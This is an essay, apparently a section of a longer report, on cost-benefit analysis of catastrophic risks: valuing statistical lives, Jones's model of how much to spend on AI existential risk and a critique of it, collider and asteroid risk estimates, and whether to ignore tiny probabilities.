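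Health economists often value years of life instead of lives, which brings the estimated benefit closer to the cost. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is one year in full health. American researchers often treat a medical intervention as good value if it costs less than $50,000 per QALY, a threshold that became common in the mid-1990s. Shulman and Thornley say that updating it for inflation and growth would raise it to more than $100,000. At $100,000, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, slightly more than the package's rounded cost of $400 billion. If 80% of that benefit goes to people already alive, their share is about $330 billion, which covers the itemised cost of $319.6 billion but not the rounded cost. At $50,000, the whole package costs more than this risk reduction is worth, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its measures would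 still be worth funding.

### A shared risk

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the risks of particular jobs and products, where one person may die while almost everyone else lives on. The estimate may not apply when billions would die together.

A cut of 0.055 percentage points over ten years lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year. Researchers often ask people about changes of around 1 in 10,000, so the size of this one is no obstacle to valuing it. The total is enormous because 330 million people each get a small benefit, which is also why a rule about car brakes can be worth billions of dollars.

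It may matter more that the risk is shared. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the wealth a person leaves at death still has value to others. If the heirs die in the same catastrophe, or live on in a ruined economy, that wealth is worth less, and the formula gives a higher VSL. Workers' pay also reflects only what they would accept for a risk to themselves, and most people would pay something to keep their children and friends alive too. The calculation leaves out survivors' suffering and the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. Shulman and Thornley add that starving in a nuclear winter or dying in an engineered pandemic is worse than dying in a car crash. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher VSL for cancer on similar grounds.

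The ordinary VSL probably understates the value of removing a shared risk, but nobody has measured how much these considerations would add, and we have no good way to estimate it. Most studies that ask people to choose between risks to others' lives find no special aversion to deaths that occur together, so it would be rash to assume that voters would pay a large premium.

### Can people pay that much?

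Applying the VSL to a whole population raises a harder problem. Martin and Pindyck point out that, at the values regulators use, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion. They put the present value of US national income over the next 40 years at about $800 trillion. Americans could not pay nearly four times what they will earn in 40 years, however much they wanted to live.

The reason is that each further payment hurts more than the last. Giving up 1% of your income is a nuisance, and giving up 90% of it may leave you hungry. Martin and Pindyck build this into a formula for comparing deaths with lost consumption. They assume that a small risk of death is worth seven times lifetime consumption multiplied by the risk, and that extra consumption loses value at a rate economists commonly assume. If a fraction φ of the population dies, the loss of welfare is then the same as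 if everybody's consumption fell by

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 7φ)

Simply multiplying deaths by the VSL would give 7φ instead. The two agree when φ is small and come apart as it grows.

| Share of the population expected to die | Equivalent loss of consumption, multiplying by the VSL | Equivalent loss of consumption, Martin and Pindyck's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055% | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
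| 100% | 700% | 88% |

The first row is Shulman and Thornley's package, which lowers the expected share of Americans killed by 0.055 percentage points. The limit on what people can pay barely affects that row, but it largely determines the result in the last row, because nobody can give up seven times what they will ever consume. So a total such as the $1 quadrillion that Posner put on a bioterrorist attack, which nobody could pay, makes sense only as a step in a calculation, to be multiplied by a small change in probability.

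Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate that shows the same gap for one person. Hugonnier and colleagues found a VSL of about $8.4 million, but calculated that the average person would pay only about $447,000 to escape certain death. The package should be valued at the VSL because it offers people a small improvement in their chances, and they pay for small improvements at the higher rate. At $447,000 per life, its 181,500 lives would be worth about $81 billion before discounting, and it would fail badly.

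Martin and Pindyck mainly ask how much a society would give up to eliminate pandemics. They assume that pandemics arrive at random, once every 50 years on average, and that each kills about 4% of the population on average, which they take to have been the American death rate in the 1918 influenza. In their model, survivors consume as much as before, and the economy also suffers occasional crashes, which kill nobody but make everyone poorer. Under their central assumptions, people would permanently give up about 10% of their annual consumption to eliminate pandemics. If pandemics came twice as often, and crashes were more frequent but smaller, they would give up about 18%. But 4% looks too high for 1918. The usual estimate is about 675,000 American deaths, or roughly 0.65% of the population, and using that as the average death rate would lower the model's 10% to about 2%.

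At least a third of the 10% depends on the crashes. People who expect that they may be poorer later value each later dollar more, and in this model they also value avoiding a further loss more. Without crashes, they would still give up at least 5%. Martin and Pindyck also tried a lower VSL, two or three times lifetime consumption instead of seven, because they accept that the usual figure overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake. The result was still between 4% and 9%, or $0.5–1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, was then about $8 billion.

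These percentages are the most that people would pay to end pandemics completely, which no programme can guarantee, and not what prevention would cost. They also cover more than people now alive, since the model runs forever and treats the descendants the victims would have had as if they too had died. This probably matters less than it sounds, because the model discounts future consumption at 8% a year, which puts about nine-tenths of the weight on the next thirty years.

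A programme that is worth its cost on its own may not be worth it once other programmes are paid for. *Death and Destruction*, a set of slides for a talk (Martin and Pindyck 2017), describes a society that faces five possible catastrophes, each of which would cost less to prevent than prevention is worth. It may still be right to prevent only three, because paying to prevent the first few makes people poorer, so the cost of the next one hurts more. This would be a serious problem for programmes that each took 10% of consumption. Shulman and Thornley's programme takes about $121 per American a year, and American consumption in 2017 was about $41,000 per person, so paying for it would hardly change what people could afford to spend on other dangers.

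### Rich and poor

If the VSL rises with wealth, a government that used each person's own figure would spend more to protect the rich. American agencies avoid this by using one figure for everybody. They have also mostly resisted varying it by age. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that would have doubled the VSL for people under 18 in some of its analyses, but in February 2026 it announced a return to a single value for all ages (Federal Register 2026). Its reasons included the small number of studies behind the doubling and the sudden drop in value at age 18.

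A single figure can also be unfair to the poor by making them pay for more safety than they would choose to buy. Suppose someone's lifetime consumption is $400,000, a quarter of the American average in Martin and Pindyck's paper, and their VSL is seven times that, or $2.8 million. The package would then be worth about $1,540 to them, or $780 after discounting at 7%. At the discounted value, they would lose if the government charged everyone the average cost of about $1,210. If it taxed people in proportion to their consumption, they would pay about $300 and gain.

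The 2023 circular's more general answer was to give extra weight to costs and benefits that fall on people with low incomes, on the idea that a dollar matters more to someone who has few. Cordes objects that this combines two questions in a single number, whether a policy is worth its cost and whether it treats people fairly. He would rather show who gains and who pays and leave the weighing to politicians. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* criticizes the assumption behind the weights that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income. The weights ended when the circular was withdrawn. Cordes's approach seems good enough for Shulman and Thornley's package, because the reduction in risk is the same for everyone and only the tax is left to settle.

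Comparisons between countries are more troubling. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the VSL rises by only 0.5–0.6% for each 1% rise in income. On those estimates, a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of between a quarter and a third of the American one. In their own model the VSL is proportional to wealth, which would make it a tenth. A poor country may have good reason to use its lower VSL for its own budget, because the money could go to clean water or vaccines that its people need more. But the VSL measures only how much a country's citizens would give up for their own safety, so it would be absurd to conclude that one American's death is as bad as the deaths of three or four people in a poor country.

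Leaving foreigners out has a larger effect than valuing their lives at a low dollar amount. Americans make up less than 4% of the people the package would protect. If we add everyone else at $1 million per life, the benefit before discounting rises from $1.27 trillion to about $6 trillion.

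## How large a share of national income could be justified?

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American national income a year for ten years. It passes a cost-benefit test, but the best programme could be far larger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated the best amount to spend on reducing one danger, human extinction caused by AI. Giving no weight to future generations, he concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered. Under his baseline assumptions, the best amount is 15.8%.

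These percentages appear too high for the model's assumptions, because it seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If we count the cost of all ten years, a 1% risk justifies no spending at his baseline, and at most about 2% of GDP a year if the money is extremely effective, though larger risks still justify very large sums.

### Covid-19 and a rough sum

Jones compares the risk from AI to the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that likely to cause a catastrophe over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

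Jones doesn't rely on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of them. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. Research that prevents extinction, by contrast, protects every country, whoever pays for it.

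A better guide is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, while American GDP is about $85,000 per person. The sum can exceed a year's income because it buys a better chance of living another forty years or so. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5%. Over one decade, it is about 12% a year. These sums are for removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much each extra dollar reduces it.

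### The spending rule

In Jones's model, one average person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Anyone who survives enjoys a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption now, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best level of spending, the last dollar must do as much good as it would if the person consumed it:

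u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If we multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c)c, we get

x ÷ c = η × δ(x) × βV ÷ [u′(c)c]

where η is the responsiveness of the risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. So the ratio of spending to consumption equals this responsiveness, times the risk, times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

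Jones works through a cautious example. American consumption is about $56,000 per person a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. He supposes that a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by only 0.01% of itself, and that the risk is 1%. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

which suggests spending at least 1.8 cents on safety for every dollar consumed. Neither of the first two numbers is a measurement. In slides for a talk in July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% from a responsiveness ten times as large and a risk a tenth as large.

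### The results

To get beyond the rough example, Jones needs a formula for how the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove a share φ of it, and the parameter a sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. At baseline, δ₀ is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old who now has 40 years to live will have only 30 left. Jones therefore lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million and discounts it by 1% a year, which makes it worth about 120 years of consumption.

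| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
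| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best share of national income to spend can fall when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate four-fifths of the removable risk, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one, in addition to the present one, nearly doubles the original 15.8% to 29.5%.

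Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, and so on, with every value in a range equally likely. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These frequencies show how the answer varies across the ranges Jones chose, not how likely it is that spending 1% would be right.

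The version published by the University of Chicago Press keeps the paper's main figures, but Jones now places the risk in the next "decade or two". He gave the same results in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, where he put the minimum at more than $310 billion a year.

### When the best amount is zero

It makes sense to spend nothing if even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as

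ξ × T × WTP < 1

The first term, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP per person. At baseline, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and the product of the three terms is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

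If the initial risk is 0.1% and nothing else changes, WTP falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3. The first dollar then buys about 30 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The product would also fall below 1 if the money were a fifth as effective or the removable share a fifth as large. Changing one uncertain number by a factor of five or ten can therefore change the model's answer from very large spending to zero.

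### Counting all ten years

The T in this condition is questionable. Paying for ten years buys more safety than paying for one, but it also costs ten times as much, so the length of the period should roughly cancel out.

When Jones works out how much safety x buys, he treats x as a share of income spent in every year of the decade. But he measures the value of life in single years of consumption, and compares it with the loss of x as though that loss lasted only one year. The result conflicts with his own rough calculation, in which removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and remove only a third of that risk, a benefit worth about $33,000.

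If we count all ten years of costs, the condition for spending nothing becomes ξ × WTP < 1. At baseline the product is 0.3, or 0.42 without Jones's approximation, so the best amount is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The table shows the solutions to the same equations both ways, varying only the initial risk from baseline.

| Initial risk | Best share of GDP a year, as Jones calculates it | Best share when we count ten years of costs |
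|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

With risks ten times as large as Jones assumed, the calculation gives the same shares of national income as his. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so anyone who accepts those answers still gets very large shares. (*How small or uncertain can the probability be?* discusses whether to accept them.) A much higher value of life would have the same effect. Jones points out that AI might make people richer and help them live longer, but it would have to make their remaining lives worth ten times as much to bring back 15.8% at a 1% risk. By a rough calculation, more than four-fifths of the simulation runs would also now give zero, instead of a third.

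The cautious example needs the same adjustment. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, so spread over ten years it is only 0.18% a year. The total is about $1,000 per person, slightly less than the $1,210 that Shulman and Thornley's package would cost.

There is also a ceiling on what could be worth spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result about information security by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Jones's formula for the risk has the same ceiling. At baseline, the removable risk amounts to 0.6 of a year's GDP, and 37% of that, spread over ten years, is about 2.2% of GDP a year. Spending even 1% a year would be justified only if the money were much more effective than Jones assumes, with a year's GDP eliminating nearly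 nine-tenths of the removable risk.

### What would the money buy?

All these answers depend on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which Jones assumes because nobody has measured it. He listed the evidence for it among the open questions at the end of his July slides. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, slides for the same meeting, the economist Danial Lashkari rewrote the spending rule in dollars and put two question marks over the assumed responsiveness of 0.01.

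At $10 million per life, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion straightforward to justify. Spending that amount once would cost about $290 per American and be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least about 1 in 34,000.

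At Jones's baseline, the money would fall short of this seemingly modest requirement. If it takes a whole year's GDP to lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, then $100 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 90,000. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction for their package that makes each dollar more than twenty times as effective. That is also a guess, but it concerns a list of particular measures, and the cheapest useful measures usually do far more per dollar than the average. Jones's smooth curve largely excludes such bargains. A government could reasonably doubt that 1% of GDP would be well spent and still start by funding the best few billion dollars' worth of projects.

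Current spending is small enough that some inexpensive ways to reduce the risk probably remain. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted in DT Next, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. One per cent of American GDP is about 3,000 times as much, and roughly equals Lashkari's figure for all American investment in AI. The column notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend the money. A sudden increase on that scale would probably raise the salaries of the few experienced researchers long before it trained many new ones.

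The money spent on precautions may not be the main sacrifice. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides a fixed supply of computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company proceeds at full speed over 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%, and customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. When the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they don't measure how effective safety research is. They do show that safety might require slower or scarcer AI services, a loss that a share of GDP set aside for research grants would not include.

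Joshua Gans, also an economist, goes further in *i think we will be ok*. He thinks the only method we know for reducing the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. The second claim is a prediction about what companies and governments will do, so it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake. But Gans's view suggests that Jones's question is too narrow, because Jones assumes AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Lashkari similarly points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Once slowing down is an option, we have to weigh the benefits people would lose by waiting (*Can the same reasoning favour taking the risk?*).

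### One person for a whole society

In Jones's calculation, the average person pays for safety and receives all the benefit. A real country would pay for its own precautions, but everyone on Earth would benefit, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier finds Jones's broad conclusion hard to dispute but doubts that countries would spend anything close to the amount Jones calculates.

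Chevalier uses asteroid defence as an example of what governments do in practice. She estimates that American efforts since 2015 have halved the country's risk of a devastating strike, which was about 2.4 in a million each year. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by 12 in a million. The efforts cost about $3 billion, which implies a value of around $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Public opposition doesn't explain the gap, because only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

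Chevalier suggests that spending is low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. That seems more likely than another possibility she allows, that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Few people know what their government spends on asteroids, let alone what it pays per expected death prevented, so the low spending is better evidence about politics than about how much people value their own lives.

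In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner raise a different difficulty: a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may decide for everybody, and these people may be unusually willing to gamble. They also think that individuals may accept risks to themselves more readily than humanity should accept a shared one, in which case the best amount to spend is larger than Jones's method implies.

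Their own estimates are much higher than Jones's. They consider a 1% chance that AI causes immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. In every case they calculate, society would give up at least 12% of its consumption each year, forever, to escape both. These figures are the most society would pay to eliminate the danger, whereas Jones looks for the best amount to spend on reducing it. They also value an endless future in which AI makes the economy grow very quickly, so a large part of what society pays to protect would belong to people not yet born.

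### A danger that comes only once

In Jones's model, the danger arrives on one known date, and anyone who survives it is safe from AI for good. If it could arrive at any time, money spent late in the decade might come too late, which favours spending early. If it continued after the decade, people would have to keep paying for precautions, and the first ten years of them would leave the future less secure than the model assumes.

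A continuing danger could also make people less willing to pay. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) treats extinction risk as a source of impatience, because someone who may not be alive in thirty years has less reason to make sacrifices for that time. Jones can represent other dangers through the discount factor β, and he expects them to make little difference if they are small. If AI remained dangerous after the first ten years, the effect could be much larger. The first decade's precautions would then be worth most if they led to methods that also kept people safe later.

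Lashkari would let the government begin with a moderate programme, find out which measures work, and spend more if the danger grows or the results are good. This fits the uncertainty about effectiveness better than committing to a fixed share of GDP for ten years. But some preparations take years, and if the government waits for clear evidence of danger, it may be too late for any amount of spending to reduce the risk much.

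## How small or uncertain can the probability be?

Counting only people now alive limits how much even the worst catastrophe can matter. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth $3.3 billion to Americans, and lowering it by one in a billion is worth $3.3 million. At one in a trillion, the benefit is $3,300, which is too little to justify a large precaution.

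When future people count too, the limit is so high that it makes little practical difference. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^46 future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10^30 would save 10^16 expected lives, more than a million times the number of people on Earth. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines as the view that a chance of a large enough prize, however tiny the chance, is better than any good we could have for certain. Someone who counts only present people avoids this, because the most any precaution can do is save all 8 billion of us. A one-in-8-billion chance of doing that is worth the same as saving one person for certain.

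The case based on people alive today therefore depends on getting the probability roughly right. If the estimated probability is a thousand times too high, a benefit calculated as $3.3 billion is really $3.3 million.

### The collider

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. It would smash gold nuclei together, and the debris might include a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had converted the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying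 the Moon or the stars.

Two groups of physicists used such observations to calculate upper limits on the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years. Busza and colleagues relied on the survival of the Moon, while Dar and colleagues used how often stars explode. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent then multiplied limits like these by the 6 billion people alive at the time. The table applies his method to all of these limits.

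| Calculation | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Upper limit on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Dar and colleagues also gave a limit of 2 in a million for the probability of a slow disaster that might take up to a billion years, but such a disaster would kill hardly anyone now alive.

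Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists had presented their limits as reassuring. In their first version, Busza and colleagues wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although a probability that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, they withdrew such remarks and said that they found the theoretical arguments convincing enough by themselves.

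These figures are only upper limits. The Moon's survival is consistent with a risk of zero, and Kent accepted that the risk is zero if current theory is right. But he argued that if a limit is our only reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. Brookhaven would never have received permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so a limit of 120 expected deaths isn't reassuring enough. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Someone who judges risks by each person's prospects might agree, since nobody's chance of death would exceed 2 in 100 million, but anyone who accepts the premises of the present-people case has to do the multiplication.

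Kent also compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which did not allow a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied to the whole population, the same standard allows a yearly risk of extinction of only about 10^-15, or 10^-22 if future generations count. This comparison is weaker because the waste rules are far stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. At $10 million per life, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of five deaths is worth only $50. A government may have good reason to be strict about risks it imposes on people who gain nothing from them, but it could not afford to apply the same standard to every danger.

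Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Kent put the asteroid risk at about one in a billion a year, which at today's population means about eight expected deaths a year. He argued that one danger does not excuse adding another, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He allowed that the scientific benefits might justify a small risk, but said the experiment's defenders would then have to argue for that instead of calling the risk negligible.

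### When the calculation may be wrong

A very small calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, it gives the chance of disaster assuming that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. With 8 billion people alive, the number of expected deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

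A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives are at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15.

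The collider's safety case turned out to have an important flaw. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the experts' conclusion held.

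This outcome suggests a limit to the argument. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. They applied their formula to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, supposing that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be tolerable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. But a flaw in a safety argument usually doesn't make the activity dangerous, so that chance might be one in a million or less, particularly if there are other reasons to think the disaster cannot happen.

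Independent arguments are the best remedy. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars we can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were unconnected, all three would fail only one time in a million. But the arguments share some physics, so the true figure is probably higher. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the study's authors mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that low. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the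 aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act we cannot prove safe. We cannot prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Their correction matters only for very small probabilities. If someone estimates a risk at 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes it, and a larger error could make the true risk lower as easily as higher.

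### The asteroid

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids much better, because craters on the Moon record how often objects of each size have struck. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, were most concerned about objects roughly 2 kilometres across. Dust from such an impact could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide. They assumed that an impact of this kind would kill 1.5 billion people and happen about twice every million years, an average of 3,000 deaths a year.

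Each person's risk of dying this way was then about 1 in 2 million a year. With deaths from large tsunamis included, the risk over a lifetime was about 1 in 20,000, though it could have been anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. That was higher than an average American's risk of dying in an earthquake, flood or severe storm. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue*, a newspaper report on related work by Chapman and Morrison, compared it to the risk of dying in a plane crash. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs are so rare that they added only about 50 deaths a year to the average, so the case for looking rested mainly on disasters that most of humanity would survive.

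Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre wide, and NASA did, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) shows that planetary defense spending stayed below $4 million a year until 2010, then rose to about $150 million in 2019. The total for 2008 to 2019 was roughly $485 million. Dreier doubts that new arguments about the danger caused the increase, and gives more credit to plans for sending astronauts to an asteroid and to a Maryland laboratory that needed a new mission.

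By April 2025 astronomers had found more than 38,000 near-Earth objects, but only about 45% of all those at least 140 metres wide, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The search programme's budget that year was $41 million. NASA is building a $1.6 billion space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed up the search, and Congress gave the project $300 million for 2026, as The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. With years or decades of warning, a similar mission could plausibly deflect an object of about that size, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025).

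The searches have lowered the estimated risk without moving any dangerous asteroid. Once astronomers have calculated an object's orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century, so most of the remaining risk comes from objects they haven't found. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, cites a 2003 NASA report that predicted about 150 expected deaths a year by 2008, and an estimate of 91 a year from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). Part of the fall from 3,000 probably reflects better science. For example, Chapman (2001), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, notes that astronomers had long put the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre at about 1,500, but were by then debating whether it was 700 or 1,100.

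At 91 deaths a year, the remaining risk no longer justifies unlimited spending. About four of those deaths would be American, so eliminating the risk would be worth just under $40 million a year to Americans. That is close to the search budget, but the space telescope costs about $130 million a year, spread over 12 years of operation. Its cost is easier to justify if we count the other 87 deaths, or the damage that smaller impacts could do to cities. Chevalier's estimate that asteroid defence has cost only $750,000 per American life was based on a risk about 180 times as high as 91 deaths a year implies. If the lower figure is right, the cost per life is much higher.

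### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. One case that worries him is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises you an immense reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. If you go by expected value and the reward is large enough, you should hand over the wallet even if you think there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise.

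The main difficulty with ignoring small risks is that many of them can add up to one that matters. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and there are 1,000 unconnected ways in which everyone might die, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million. We would ignore all of them, although together they amount to a risk of about 1 in 2,000, or 4 million expected deaths. Under the same rule, we would never wear a seat belt, because the chance of a fatal injury on any one car trip is only about one in ten million.

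Whether we ignore a risk would also depend on how we describe it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every theory of this kind has the problem. The asteroid impact that Morrison and colleagues feared most has a chance of about 1 in 500,000 each year, or 1 in 5,000 over a century. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, an official planning next year's budget would ignore it, but an official planning for the century would not. We could reply that all the ways of killing everyone should count as one outcome. That is more natural in the present-people case than elsewhere, because every version of extinction kills the same 8 billion people. But we would then need a similar rule for disasters that kill 7 billion people, or 5 billion, and it is hard to say which disasters would not need one.

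Barrington adds that people who ignore small risks also ignore the differences between them. Suppose a laboratory can run an experiment in two ways, one with a 1-in-2-million chance of killing everyone and the other with a 1-in-2-billion chance. The safer version would save nearly 4,000 expected lives, but if the laboratory ignored both risks, it would have no reason to choose that version, even at no extra cost.

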